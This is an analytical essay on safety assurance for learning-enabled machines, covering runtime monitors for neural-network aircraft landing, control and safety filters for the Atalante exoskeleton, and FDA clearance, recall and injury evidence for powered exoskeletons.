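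The alternative is to assume that the network will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the system to catch its errors. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue for this approach in machines that use large general-purpose AI models, and recommend the Simplex architecture, with a monitor and a backup controller as in Auto GCAS. For a landing aircraft, the natural backup manoeuvre is to climb away and try again, which it can do until very late in the approach. The monitor and the backup can be conventional software, which engineers can trace and certify at level A.

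This shifts what engineers must prove from the network to the monitor. Suppose the network gives a dangerously wrong position once in 10,000 landings and the target is at most one undetected error in a billion landings. The monitor can then miss at most one in 100,000 of these errors. To show this by testing alone, engineers would have to test the monitor on about 300,000 independent examples of dangerous errors, and it would have to catch them all. A proof that the monitor catches every error above a certain size would replace much of this testing, but only for errors that meet the proof's assumptions.

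The monitor also needs information that does not come from the network. The geometric check uses the network's own corners, so it misses errors that are consistent with each other. A satellite position accurate to 30 m would expose the 184 m mistake and, for most parallel runways, a landing on the wrong one, even if it were too imprecise for landing. But airlines may want a camera for times when satellite signals are jammed, and this check would then be unavailable when the aircraft most depended on the camera. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, which makes an independent check on the image itself hard to build.

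EASA's framework allows both approaches. Alongside learning assurance, it includes a separate part on reducing the risk that remains when developers cannot fully open the "AI black box". For the highest levels, the case for an independent monitor seems stronger at present, because engineers can examine the monitor's assumptions one at a time. Learning assurance would still be necessary, because the network has to be right nearly all the time. Each time the monitor rejects the network's position estimate for more than a moment, the aircraft may have to abandon its approach and burn more fuel flying another.

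## Controlling a self-balancing exoskeleton with a person inside

Atalante is a powered exoskeleton made by the French company Wandercraft for people with paralysed or weakened legs. Most other exoskeletons for paralysed people rely on the wearer to stay upright with crutches. Atalante balances itself and its wearer, which frees the wearer's hands but means that a control error can make both of them fall. *Towards Restoring Locomotion for Paraplegics* (Gurriet, Finet and colleagues, 2018) reported the first crutch-free exoskeleton walking by people with paraplegia.

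An exoskeleton in mid-step has to finish the step, unlike a landing aircraft, which can climb away and try again if its camera can no longer detect the runway. In 2019 a team from Caltech and Wandercraft added a safety filter to the Atalante exoskeleton to give the wearer more freedom, whereas the filters on aircraft restrict what a pilot can do.

### Replaying a planned gait

Each of Atalante's legs has six motorised joints, three at the hip, one at the knee and two at the ankle. Encoders measure the angle of every joint, inertial sensors measure the tilt of the torso, pelvis and shins, and force sensors under the feet detect contact with the floor.

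Engineers work out how the machine will walk before anyone puts it on. They measure the wearer's mass, height, thigh and shank, estimate the rest of the body from published averages, and combine this model with one of the exoskeleton. An optimisation program then searches for joint movements that make the combined model walk stably. The engineers repeat this for many masses, heights, step lengths and step durations, and train a neural network on the results. For a given wearer, the network supplies a target angle for each of the 12 joints at every moment of a step. An ordinary feedback controller at each joint drives that joint towards its target angle.

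The foot rarely lands exactly when planned. When it lands early, the controller starts the next step at once. To keep the joints from jerking, it adds a correction to the planned motion so that each joint starts from its actual angle and speed. The correction fades to zero during the step. Another controller keeps the swinging foot parallel to the floor so that it lands flat.

*Feedback Control of an Exoskeleton for Paraplegics* (2018) describes the resulting gait as locally exponentially stable, which means that small deviations from it die away quickly, but large ones may not. The first experiments reached only about 0.1 m/s, a fifteenth of a brisk walking pace.

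### Balancing over a foot

Balance depends on the centre of pressure, the point on the floor where the upward force on the feet is centred. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Data-Driven Predictive Control for Robust and Reactive Exoskeleton Locomotion Synthesis*, give its relation to the motion of the body. If the centre of mass stays at a constant height z and the body's rotation does not change, then

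c = x − (z/g)·a,

where c is the centre of pressure, x the horizontal position of the centre of mass, a its horizontal acceleration and g the acceleration due to gravity. Feet can push on the floor but cannot pull on it, so c can never leave the area under and between the feet that are on the ground.

Rearranging gives a = (g/z)·(x − c). The centre of mass accelerates further ahead if it is ahead of the centre of pressure, like a falling pendulum. For a centre of mass 1 m above the floor, an offset between the two that starts at rest doubles in 0.42 seconds. In 0.8 seconds, the duration of one step in the 2019 tests, it grows about sixfold.

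The ankles can correct a small offset by moving the centre of pressure within the foot, but for a larger one the machine has to step. The capture point, x + v·√(z/g), where v is the horizontal speed of the centre of mass, determines which is needed. If this point lies under the feet, the ankles can in principle bring the body to rest. Otherwise the machine needs to place a foot on that point.

### An unpredictable passenger

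The wearer makes up much of the mass the controller has to balance, and is the part engineers know least about. In *Robust walking control of a lower limb rehabilitation exoskeleton*, Luo, Androwis and colleagues (2023) identify the uncertain forces between patient and machine as a key difficulty. Some patients' legs hang passively, some push with partly recovered muscles, and some go into spasm without warning. The wearer can also lean, reach or turn, and the Atalante exoskeleton has only partial control of the upper body. Loose straps let a leg move inside the frame.

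Even a harmless action by the wearer can disrupt the planned motion. *Neural Networks Trained via Reinforcement Learning Stabilize Walking* describes a simulated classical controller that resisted pushes well but would need retuning if the user picked up a bag of groceries. If the exoskeleton and wearer together weigh 135 kg, a 5 kg bag held 40 cm in front of their shared centre of mass moves the centre of mass forward by 1.4 cm. If the controller does not correct for this, the offset grows to almost 9 cm in a 0.8-second step.

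The machine and the floor also introduce errors, because the frame bends under load and floors differ in grip. The 2019 team added one degree to some ankle targets to compensate for the bending.

### Letting the leg move inside a tube

Gurriet, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Variable Assistance for Lower Body Exoskeletons*, aimed to help patients regaining the use of their muscles. A machine that moves the legs along a fixed path leaves these patients with nothing to do. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, adult mice with severed spinal cords recovered stepping better when a training robot gave partial help and allowed some variation. Those researchers suspected that rigid guidance causes a form of learned helplessness in the spinal cord. Their results are a reason to try partial assistance in people but don't show that people benefit from it.

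The team freed two joints, the forward-and-back motion of the hip and knee of the swinging leg. All the other joints kept following the plan. The motors of the freed joints cancelled friction and the weight of the frame, and supplied some of the torque for the planned movement, so that the wearer could move the leg without much resistance. A filter then kept each joint inside a tube, a band of permitted angles around the planned one that moves along with it. The barrier function was

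h = 1 − ((q_des − q)/q_bound)²,

where q is the joint's angle, q_des the planned angle and q_bound half the width of the tube. It is 1 when the joint is exactly on plan and 0 at the edge. The team could set q_bound anywhere from 0.5 to 7.5 degrees.

The method is an early relative of the one in Guardrails. The backup manoeuvre is simply to track the plan with the usual joint controller, and h_min is the lowest value of h in a simulation of this manoeuvre to the end of the step. Apart from a damping term, the filter then applies a share λ = (1 − h_min)³ of the tracking torque. For a tube of ±4 degrees, if the joint is never further off plan than it is now, the shares are:

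| Distance from the plan | h_min | Share of the tracking torque |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.94 | 0.02% |
| 2° | 0.75 | 1.6% |
| 3° | 0.44 | 18% |
| 3.6° | 0.19 | 53% |
| 4° | 0 | 100% |

The wearer therefore feels almost nothing in the middle half of the tube and meets firm resistance near its edge.

The computer cannot predict how hard the wearer will push, so it allows for any torque on the joint between two limits, which the team set by measuring the largest torques that subjects could produce. Two simulations are enough, one at each limit, because in this model more torque in one direction always moves the joint further in that direction. Any torque between the limits therefore produces a path between the two simulated ones.

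The backup also has to be strong enough to keep the joint within the tube. In an invented example, the joint controller pushes back with 8 N·m per degree of error, so a wearer who pushes steadily with 40 N·m holds the joint 5 degrees off plan, even with the full tracking torque. No filter built on this controller could guarantee a tube of ±4 degrees against that push. A narrower tube would require a stiffer controller or a wearer who can't push as hard.

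### Eight able-bodied subjects

The team first hung the empty exoskeleton in the air and ran it for 30 steps with tubes of several shapes. The joints stayed inside every tube.

Eight able-bodied people then walked in the exoskeleton, with masses from 58 to 91 kg and heights from 1.62 to 1.93 m. The steps were 16 cm long and took 0.8 seconds, a speed of 0.2 m/s. Each five-minute trial began with 90 seconds of full assistance, followed by a 30-second transition and three minutes at the level under test, which was either full assistance or a tube of ±4 degrees. Every subject did both trials twice, once staying passive and once doing whatever felt necessary to follow the gait. Small vibrating motors on the legs signalled when a joint was approaching the edge of its tube.

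The team estimated each subject's effort from oxygen use and carbon dioxide output. Passive subjects used about as much energy with the tube as with full assistance. Subjects who tried to follow the gait used more energy with the tube, and on average they followed it more accurately than when they were passive. Under full assistance, trying made little difference, presumably because the machine was already doing the work. The team shows one subject's joint angles, which stayed inside the tube in all the trials.

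One subject also walked with five levels of assistance, from full assistance to a tube of ±7.5 degrees and back, on three consecutive days. Effort and tracking error both rose as the tube widened and fell as it narrowed, so tiredness does not explain the rise.

These results show that the width of the tube controls how much work a healthy person does. None of the subjects had paralysis or spasms, and a spasm might exceed a limit based on the strongest deliberate push. The subjects also found the planned gait unnatural and hard to follow, so in his thesis Gurriet tried a filter that acts on the foot instead of on each joint separately. It requires the swinging foot to move forward at least about as fast as planned but lets the wearer take longer steps. It also models how the motions of the hip and knee affect each other, which the first version ignored.

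### Why a joint in its tube can still fall

Gurriet and colleagues report that as they reduced the assistance, the operator standing behind the exoskeleton had to help keep it stable. The filter was still doing its task of keeping two joints near their planned angles, but that does not ensure that a person stays upright.

Fully describing the machine's posture takes 18 numbers. Twelve are joint angles, and the other six give the position and orientation of the pelvis in the room. The tube limits two of the joint angles and none of the six pelvis numbers. The machine could tip over the edge of its foot even with all 12 joints exactly on plan.

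The tube can also make balance harder. With a thigh and shank each 45 cm long, a hip error of 4 degrees moves the foot by about 6 cm, and a knee error of 4 degrees moves it by another 3 cm. The foot can therefore land 9 cm from its planned position on a 16 cm step while both joints stay inside their tubes. At ±7.5 degrees, the error can reach almost 18 cm, more than the whole step. The planned gait depends on the foot landing in roughly the right place to stay balanced, which probably explains why the operator had to help more as the tube widened.

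Gurriet acknowledges in the thesis that this application of his method "is not about safety". The filter is there to keep the walking pattern coherent.

Even the narrower guarantee depends on a model, and Gurriet argues that engineers can test a model but never prove it valid. The guarantee for the tube holds only if the wearer's torque stays within its limits and each joint has the inertia the engineers assumed. He adds that designers of real machines make little use of safety theory and usually set their margins by experience.

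Brunet, Pétriaux and colleagues later dealt with the missing condition more directly in *Enabling safe walking rehabilitation on the exoskeleton Atalante*. They let the wearer influence only how the swinging leg progresses along its planned path. The computer keeps planning the rest of the step and checks that the centre of pressure will stay within the supporting area despite the wearer's efforts. This check concerns balance itself, but it still relies on a model of the wearer and the machine.

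### Learning to recover from a push

Several teams have used reinforcement learning to train neural networks as controllers, usually in simulation. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues at Wandercraft, 2022) trained a network to keep a standing Atalante upright after a push. The simulated pushes peaked at 800 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult, and lasted 0.4 seconds. The network set target speeds for the joints 25 times a second, and conventional controllers drove the joints to match them.

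The team ended a training run whenever the simulated exoskeleton did something dangerous, such as bringing its feet within 2 cm of each other or hitting a joint's mechanical stop too fast, so the network learned to avoid such states. Training was faster without these rules, but the team judged that the resulting controller would be dangerous on a real exoskeleton. The team also penalised abrupt changes in the commands, because vibration can injure patients with fragile bones.

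The network learned to step, to hop, and to twist on one foot after a push from the side. In simulation it withstood front and back pushes of about 190 newton-seconds. Delivered all at once to a mass of 135 kg, such a push adds 1.4 m/s and moves the capture point by about 45 cm. That is well beyond the end of a foot, so ankle movement alone could not keep the machine from falling. The controller also worked on several real Atalantes with different users and dummies, although the training used only one average patient and treated the wearer as an outside disturbance.

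Duburcq and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantees are limited and that they verified the controller only by experiment. They note that ending dangerous training runs does not remove the need for strict safety guarantees in operation. They left out walking because balancing on one leg is precarious and the frame's bending causes more trouble.

Later work has addressed walking. In *Robust neural network controller for a lower limb exoskeleton*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) first trained a network that received the complete state of a simulated exoskeleton and wearer. They then trained a second network to imitate it using only joint sensors. The second network controlled walking almost as well under disturbances, but the reported tests were in simulation. Wandercraft is also experimenting with simulation software to speed up reinforcement learning for its personal exoskeleton,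 according to NVIDIA's *Wandercraft Begins Clinical Trials for Physical AI-Powered Personal Exoskeleton*.

Li and colleagues explain that such learning is harder for an exoskeleton than for a humanoid robot because the exoskeleton can move only as its wearer's joints allow, which leaves fewer workable movements to discover. Their method, tested on Atalante, learns from recorded walking instead. It predicts the next steps by combining pieces of the recordings, and it chooses where and when to put the foot down as the machine walks. Such combinations provably reproduce every possible motion of a linear system if the recordings are varied enough. A walking exoskeleton is not linear, so the method's predictions for Atalante are approximate.

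Learned controllers have progressed faster in exoskeletons whose wearers balance themselves. *UniExo* (2026) describes a 4.2 kg hip exoskeleton that six people wore at speeds up to 2.25 m/s. One of them also ran, turned and walked backwards in it. The controller in *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) learned entirely from simulated walking. *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) applies the same approach to standing.

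Designers can limit the harm from such a device by capping its torque, which was limited to 15 N·m in the UniExo tests and 12 N·m in the simulated hip device. The cap is easy to enforce, whatever the network has learned. A self-balancing exoskeleton can't use a cap that low, because holding up 135 kg with its centre of mass 10 cm in front of the ankles takes about 130 N·m. A motor limited to 15 N·m would let the wearer fall.

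### Predicting falls and softening them

No controller can recover from every push. *Design and Testing of a Wearable Lower-Limb Exoskeleton for Investigating Falls Prevention* warns that a device that acts only after the wearer loses balance may need impractically high torque and speed to prevent the fall. When a fall cannot be prevented, the remaining option is to make it less harmful.

*Developing safe fall strategies for lower limb exoskeletons* (2017) used optimisation to find a way of falling backwards without hitting the head. A related thesis, *Developing control strategies to mitigate injury after falling backward* (2016), found that the trunk should be upright and almost free of rotation when the body reaches the ground. Its experiments used a prototype test device rather than a complete exoskeleton.

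A protective manoeuvre also has to start early enough. *SafeFall* (2025) presents a network that predicts falls in humanoid robots. Versions that gave earlier warnings also misclassified more stable states as falls. The rate was 0.04% with 0.29 seconds of warning before the robot hit the ground, 0.16% with 0.70 seconds, and 4.1% with 1.22 seconds.

Those percentages could still mean frequent false alarms. If the network checked for a fall 50 times a second and its errors were independent, an error rate of 0.04% would mean a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Real errors probably cluster, and a designer can require several alarms in a row, but that leaves less time to respond to a real fall. In an exoskeleton, a false alarm could bring down a wearer who was in no danger of falling. SafeFall also learns to protect the robot's parts, while an exoskeleton would have to protect its wearer's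 head and bones first.

### Which methods carry a guarantee

| Method | Formal guarantee | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Planned gait | Small deviations die away, in the model | People with paraplegia |
| Joint tube | Two joints stay near the plan if the wearer's torque stays within limits | Eight able-bodied people |
| Prediction from recorded walking | Exact for linear systems, which Atalante is not | Simulation and Atalante |
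| Learned push recovery | None | Standing users and dummies |
| Learned walking from joint sensors | None reported | Simulation |
| Learned fall prediction | None reported | Humanoid robots |

None of these methods guarantees that the wearer will not fall, but research on walking robots suggests what such a guarantee might look like. Li and colleagues describe a method that models the robot as a simple pendulum and treats everything the model leaves out as an error of limited size. The robot adjusts each step to correct the last one, and engineers can then prove that its centre of mass stays within a fixed range.

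In a simplified version, each step reduces the existing deviation to a fraction r of its size and adds a new error of at most W. A deviation that starts below W/(1 − r) then stays below it. If r is 0.5 and W is 2 cm, the limit is 4 cm. The bag of groceries could add almost 9 cm of error per step, which would raise the limit to about 22 cm. That is probably too far for the machine to stay upright, although the proof would still be correct for a wearer with empty hands.

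A designer could include the bag by planning for a larger error, but the exoskeleton would then walk more slowly and cautiously. No limit covers every spasm, collision or wet floor, so a guarantee against falling also needs a declared operational domain and someone to handle situations outside it. Wandercraft (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its personal exoskeleton, Eve, for level surfaces, with a specially trained companion supervising.

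## Exoskeletons on the market: clearance, recalls and injuries

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to clear a powered exoskeleton for sale in the United States by looking at tests of the machine, studies in patients, and plans for training and supervision. The company does not have to prove that the wearer will not fall. The FDA has cleared both of Wandercraft's exoskeletons on this basis, Atalante X for patients in rehabilitation centres and Eve for use at home.

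### Rules written for the first exoskeleton

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A new kind of device normally starts in Class III, where the manufacturer has to show directly that it is safe and effective. Class II is for devices that need more than the general rules for all medical devices, but whose risks the FDA understands well enough to write specific requirements. In June 2013 Argo Medical Technologies, later called ReWalk Robotics, asked the FDA to place its ReWalk exoskeleton in Class II. The FDA did so a year later, and the order appears in the Federal Register (2015).

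These requirements, called special controls, apply to every powered leg exoskeleton and form section 890.3480 of Title 21 of the federal regulations.

| Special control | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| Materials | Show that parts touching the patient are compatible with the body |
| Electrical and mechanical safety | Test for interference, shock, heat, and battery and wireless problems |
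| Software | Verify and validate it, and analyse its hazards |
| Design | Ensure that shape and materials suit the intended use |
| Bench tests | Test durability, then test commands and safeguards in worst-case conditions |
| Clinical tests | Study patients with the proposed supervision and surroundings, and record adverse events |
| Training | Teach clinicians, users and companions to recognise safe places and use the safety features |
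| Labelling | Provide warnings, instructions and a summary of the clinical tests |

None of these controls sets a maximum rate of falls or failures. The clinical tests must show a "reasonable assurance" of safe use, and FDA reviewers judge what is reasonable.

Later manufacturers can get clearance by comparing their product with one already on the market, known as the predicate. The new product must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA cleared two other exoskeletons, Indego and Ekso, in 2016 as equivalents of ReWalk, according to *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons* (He, Eguren and colleagues, 2017).

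One claim of equivalence can build on another. The FDA's *510(k) Summary* (2023) compares Atalante X with the first Atalante, which was for stroke patients, and with Indego, which people with spinal cord injuries were already using. Indego detects a fall as it happens and moves the wearer into a position that reduces the risk of injury. For Atalante X, the same row of the comparison lists only a safety rail. Wandercraft concluded that the differences raised no new questions, and the FDA accepted this. The conclusion is reasonable if the rail is always there, but the claim of equivalence then depends on equipment outside the exoskeleton.

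### Three standards and no failure rate

Manufacturers usually meet many of the special controls by following international standards. The most general is ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices. A manufacturer following it lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, reduces the risks that are too high, and checks that the measures work. The standard also covers the qualifications of the people involved and requires a file documenting the whole process, according to He and colleagues.

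Under ISO 14971, each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them. To reduce a risk, the standard says manufacturers should first make the design itself safer, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings and training last. Boeing's instructions had a similar order, but the company did not follow it for MCAS.

IEC 62304 covers medical software from planning to maintenance. Manufacturers assign software to class A, B or C according to the worst injury its failure could contribute to, with C for death or serious injury. The higher classes require more detailed design documents and more checks of individual parts. When choosing a class, manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, because nobody can estimate the probability of failure well. A safeguard outside the software, such as a rail that catches the wearer, can justify a lower class.

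IEC 60601-1, the standard for electrical medical equipment, limits leakage current and surface temperature, among other things, and requires the equipment to remain safe when any single part or protection fails. The manufacturer must also identify the device's "essential performance", meaning the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. Balance is an obvious candidate in a self-balancing exoskeleton, although a manufacturer could argue that an external safety system makes the risk of losing balance acceptable.

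None of the three standards sets a limit equivalent to aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A company can comply with all of them without publishing, or even calculating, how often its exoskeleton might fall.

### Atalante X and its external safety system

On 24 October 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared Atalante X for a wider group of patients. Trained operators in rehabilitation institutions could already use it with stroke patients and people with spinal cord injuries between T5 (in the upper back) and L5 (near the base of the spine). The new clearance added people with multiple sclerosis and people with spinal cord injuries as high as C4 (in the neck), which usually affect the arms and trunk as well as the legs. The predicate was the 2023 version of Atalante X.

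The exoskeleton passed bench tests of its electrical safety, resistance to interference, software, electronics and mechanics. It also passed tests of heat and repeated loading, and other tests supported a useful life of five years. The public summary gives nearly all these results only as "passed", so outsiders cannot see how large the margins were. The summary lists a smooth surface and a walking speed of about 2 km/h, and the permitted uses exclude stairs and sport.

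The exoskeleton "must be used in combination with safety system" for fall protection, and the same external system protects the wearer if the power fails. EksoNR, another exoskeleton in the FDA's comparison, locks its knees in a power failure and leaves the hips free. ReWalk collapses slowly towards a sitting position. According to He and colleagues, both approaches have problems, because a locked knee is dangerous in the middle of a step and a collapsing wearer may have no chair behind them. An external system avoids these problems wherever one is installed.

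### Fifty-one patients

Wandercraft supported the new uses with one study of past patients with spinal cord injuries and two studies of patients with multiple sclerosis, one of them still in progress. No patient had a serious adverse event, but some had fatigue, dizziness, muscle or shoulder pain, or minor skin problems.

The rule of three overstates the highest compatible rate for very small groups, so the table uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of patients.

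| Study | Patients | Serious events | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord injuries, C4 to T4 | 33 | 0 | 9% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 14 | 0 | 19% |
| Multiple sclerosis, interim report | 4 | 0 | 53% |
| All three | 51 | 0 | 6% |

The results from the 51 patients therefore rule out a serious injury rate of one in ten, but not one in 20. Adding the 21 patients from the studies in the 2023 summary, who had 24 minor events and no serious ones, would lower the upper limit on the rate to about 4%. To show that fewer than one patient in 1,000 suffers a serious event, a company would need about 3,000 patients with no serious events.

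The 2025 summary also mentions data from more than 978 patients in ordinary use. If none of them had a serious event, the limit would be 0.3%, but the summary does not report how many they had. The group includes only patients who completed at least three sessions, which would leave out anyone who stopped after an injury in the first or second.

*Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* (Previnaire, Baillet and colleagues, 2026) evidently describes the study of 33 patients, since the number of patients, their injury levels and the study design all match. Wandercraft sponsored the research, in which the patients had 546 sessions at three French centres. One man with a history of low blood pressure became dizzy and tired after three successive sessions and stopped training. No patient had a fracture.

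Previnaire and colleagues estimate an adverse event rate of 0.63% per session, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56% to 1.81%. A rate cannot be negative, so their formula is unsuitable for such rare events. An exact calculation for one affected patient in 33 gives a range from about 0.1% to 16% of patients.

Patients typically spent 22 minutes upright per session, so the 546 sessions add up to roughly 200 hours. Even with no serious events in that time, the true rate could be as high as one in about 70 hours upright. It is probably far lower, but this study is too small to show that.

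Patient safety and controller reliability are also different things. Atalante is designed for use with a safety rail, and one or two therapists were present at most sessions. Neither the FDA summary nor Previnaire and colleagues report how often the rail or a therapist had to hold a patient up. In an early study of an Ekso prototype, researchers counted a fall each time the overhead tether caught someone, even though nobody reached the floor. A similar count for Atalante X would be much better evidence of how well it balances.

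### A recall for loss of balance

On 3 April 2025, Wandercraft sent an urgent safety notice to the US owners of three Atalante X exoskeletons, in Pennsylvania and New York. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) gives the reason as a potential "to lose lateral balance and cause patient to fall". The entry does not mention whether anyone had fallen.

The FDA uses "recall" even for some corrections that leave a product in use. Wandercraft promised additional instructions by 1 May and more thorough training. In the meantime, only certified operators were to stabilise the exoskeleton, keeping at least one hand on its handles throughout the session. The FDA listed the cause as "use error", but it can revise such findings until a recall ends, and this one was still open in June 2026.

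He and colleagues quote a standard that defines the term as an unexpected action, or failure to act, that could produce a result the manufacturer or user did not intend. The definition would fit if operators had let go of the handles when they had been trained to hold on. The FDA had cleared the exoskeleton for use with a trained operator and a safety rail, and the agency may have had evidence that the operators did not follow their instructions.

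This is a problem because balancing is the machine's main function. In the pendulum model of balance, with the centre of mass 1 m above the floor, an uncorrected sideways offset of 1 cm grows to 2.5 cm in half a second and to 11 cm in a second. If an 80 kg exoskeleton carries a 70 kg wearer and the operator pushes at a height of 1 m, holding the pair steady takes about 37 newtons at 2.5 cm, which is a light push, but about 170 newtons at 11 cm. An operator who first has to reach for the handles may be too late, so the instruction makes sense. But it also makes the operator's hand part of the balance control.

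Whether a problem is classed as use error or instability affects the remedy. The FDA's original order listed "instability, falls, and associated injuries" separately from use error. Its measures against use error are clinical testing, training and labelling. For instability, it adds bench tests, software hazard analysis and device design. Treating the problem as use error therefore favours training, which ISO 14971 ranks last among risk controls.

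"Use error" may correctly describe the trigger, but the hazard is instability. A design change could have addressed both, such as a sensor in the handles that prevents the exoskeleton from starting a step unless an operator is holding on. Without a public account of what the operators did, it is hard to judge whether training was enough. That question became more important six months later, when the FDA cleared Atalante X for people with neck injuries, many of whom cannot use their arms to protect themselves in a fall.

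### Clearance for home use

The FDA received Wandercraft's application for Eve on 5 February 2026 and found the device substantially equivalent to an existing one on 3 August, 179 days later. According to Wandercraft, the permitted users are adults with spinal cord injuries at any level who can operate Eve's remote control. They may use Eve on level floors indoors and in level areas directly outside a building, such as patios, always with a trained companion.

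At home, the companion does much of what operators and safety equipment do in a clinic. The trial registration reproduced in TrialX's *self balancing personal exoskeleton* excludes companions who are not strong enough to hold the device if it loses balance or falls. User and companion train together for five two-hour sessions, which include emergency procedures and can fit into a single week. They may then go months without an emergency before they have to respond correctly to one. The 737 MAX crews faced a similar problem, although, unlike them, an Eve companion knows what to watch for.

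Little evidence is public. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists three registered trials but contained no summary of their results at the end of August. When Wandercraft announced the clearance, it reported that participants had met the main goals for walking and usability. Kessler Foundation (2026), one of the three trial sites, reported much the same. Neither gave the number of participants, falls or other adverse events.

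The registrations at least give the trial's planned size. MedPath's *Self-balancing Personal Exoskeleton for SCI (site 2)* describes a study of three to four weeks at two sites. Everyone used the exoskeleton, and 24 people had to complete the programme. DecenTrialz's *Self-balancing Personal Exoskeleton for SCI (WINY)* lists another 12 participants at the third site. If all 36 finished without a serious event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 8% per person.

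Falls per session would be a more useful measure for a device that people may use every day. Suppose each of the 36 participants had 12 sessions and nobody fell. With no falls in 432 sessions, we could be 95% confident that fewer than one session in 144 leads to a fall. Someone who walked once a day at that upper limit would fall about every five months. This example is invented and is not an estimate for Eve, but it shows how little a trial of this size can establish about long-term use at home.

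A larger trial tested home use of a different exoskeleton, the ReWalk. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, Spungen, Dematt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 161 US veterans to use a wheelchair alone or a wheelchair plus the exoskeleton. After training, the second group could use the exoskeleton at home for four months. The two groups did not differ significantly in the main measures of mental and physical health, and participants reported using the exoskeleton little.

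Spungen and colleagues conclude that the demands on companions limit use of the devices, and that the devices need to be changed to reduce those demands safely. Fifteen of the people who failed screening had no companion available. If users of a self-balancing exoskeleton needed less help from a companion, they would rely more on the controller, so the evidence about the controller would have to be stronger.

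### Fractures without falls

The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions from manufacturers and others. Its *TPLC* database page, which combines the records for each type of device, lists 17 reports for powered exoskeletons of all makes from 2021 to 2025. There were two each in 2021 and 2022, one in 2023, and six each in 2024 and 2025.

Six reports have the code for a bone fracture, two for a limb fracture and one for a hip fracture. A report can have several codes, so between six and nine of the 17 reports, or 35% to 53%, involve a fracture. The page does not break down the fractures by year. Only one report has the code for a device that tipped over and one for an unstable device, while seven have a code for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem. This suggests that some of the fractures happened without a fall.

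He and colleagues describe two such cases. In one, a user of Rex, another self-balancing exoskeleton, finished a supervised session and noticed swollen ankles and knees that evening. X-rays showed fractures in both legs. The manufacturer suspected weak bones, a spasm that had pushed the joints out of line, or ankle braces that restricted movement. In the other, a ReWalk user had a hairline ankle fracture, possibly because the machine's joints were out of line with the body's. Both users had spinal cord injuries and did not notice their fractures during the session.

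Paralysed legs often lose bone because they carry little weight. Screening for low bone density helps, but the thresholds differ between trials. Spungen and colleagues excluded people with very low bone density, a factor in 64 of their screening failures. *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* reports that one participant, despite careful screening, broke both heel bones after two introductory sessions and one training session.

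These injuries matter for control because a controller can keep the wearer upright and still break a bone. A safe set defined only by balance would include such cases. To exclude them, a designer would have to limit the forces on the wearer's bones, which requires knowing how well the exoskeleton's joints line up with the wearer's and how much load that person's bones can bear.

### Where 4.4% and 3.4% come from

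The most precise-looking figures come from *Clinical effectiveness and safety of powered exoskeleton-assisted walking* (2016), which combined 14 studies with a total of 111 patients. It reports that 4.4% of patients fell and 3.4% had a fracture during training, and concludes that exoskeletons allow patients to walk safely in real-world settings. ReWalk Robotics funded the analysis.

These percentages rest on three falls and one fracture. Three in 111 is 2.7%, and one in 111 is 0.9%. The published figures are higher, probably because common methods for combining small studies treat a result such as "none out of seven" as a low rate instead of zero. The confidence intervals are wide, from 1.0% to 10.0% for falls and from 0.7% to 8.1% for fractures.

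All three falls happened in the study of the Ekso prototype, where tethers prevented injury. Programming errors caused two of the falls and faulty crutches caused the third, so the fall rate has little relevance to current models. He and colleagues also report a later criticism that the analysis counted some patients more than once. If so, there were fewer patients than reported, and the rates were higher.

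He and colleagues object more generally that researchers often infer from the absence of falls that there is no risk of falling, even when a harness or a therapist made a real fall almost impossible. They found that trials described adverse events inconsistently and sometimes did not state whether any had occurred. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* later found information on adverse effects in only 36 of 87 studies.

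Even "no serious adverse events" can have different meanings. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability* notes that some trials do not class fractures as serious. The 2016 analysis reported no serious events despite its one fracture. Researchers must also judge whether the device caused an event. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* mentions an Atalante study in which two patients had serious events (dizziness in one, impaired speech in the other) that the researchers judged unrelated to the exoskeleton. Such judgements are necessary and may well be right, but they can lower the number of events attributed to the device.

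### Reports without a denominator

The FDA's 17 reports are almost certainly an undercount. Manufacturers must report serious injuries they learn about, but a home user may never tell the company, and a doctor who finds a fracture days later may not connect it with the exoskeleton. Malfunctions that injure nobody are even easier to undercount. According to Innolitics, which republishes FDA device data, powered exoskeletons are eligible for summary reporting, which lets manufacturers combine similar malfunctions in one report.

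The FDA has tried to collect better data. When it accepted ReWalk in 2014, it ordered the company to monitor users after sale, because a failure to prevent a fall could cause serious injury or death. According to He and colleagues, the company did not begin the monitoring study as required, received a warning letter, and did not announce the study's start until August 2016.

Even a complete count would not give a rate, because the database does not show how many people used exoskeletons or for how long. Seventeen reports between 2021 and 2025 would mean one per 100 users if 1,700 people used exoskeletons in that period, but one per 1,000 if 17,000 did. The increase from one report in 2023 to six in 2024 could mean that the devices became more dangerous, more people used them, or hospitals got better at reporting.

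An injury rate would also need a comparison, because people with fragile bones also break them during other activities. In the trial by Spungen and colleagues, one participant left after a stress fracture of the foot that the team linked to the exoskeleton. Another broke a thigh bone while moving from a wheelchair to a toilet.

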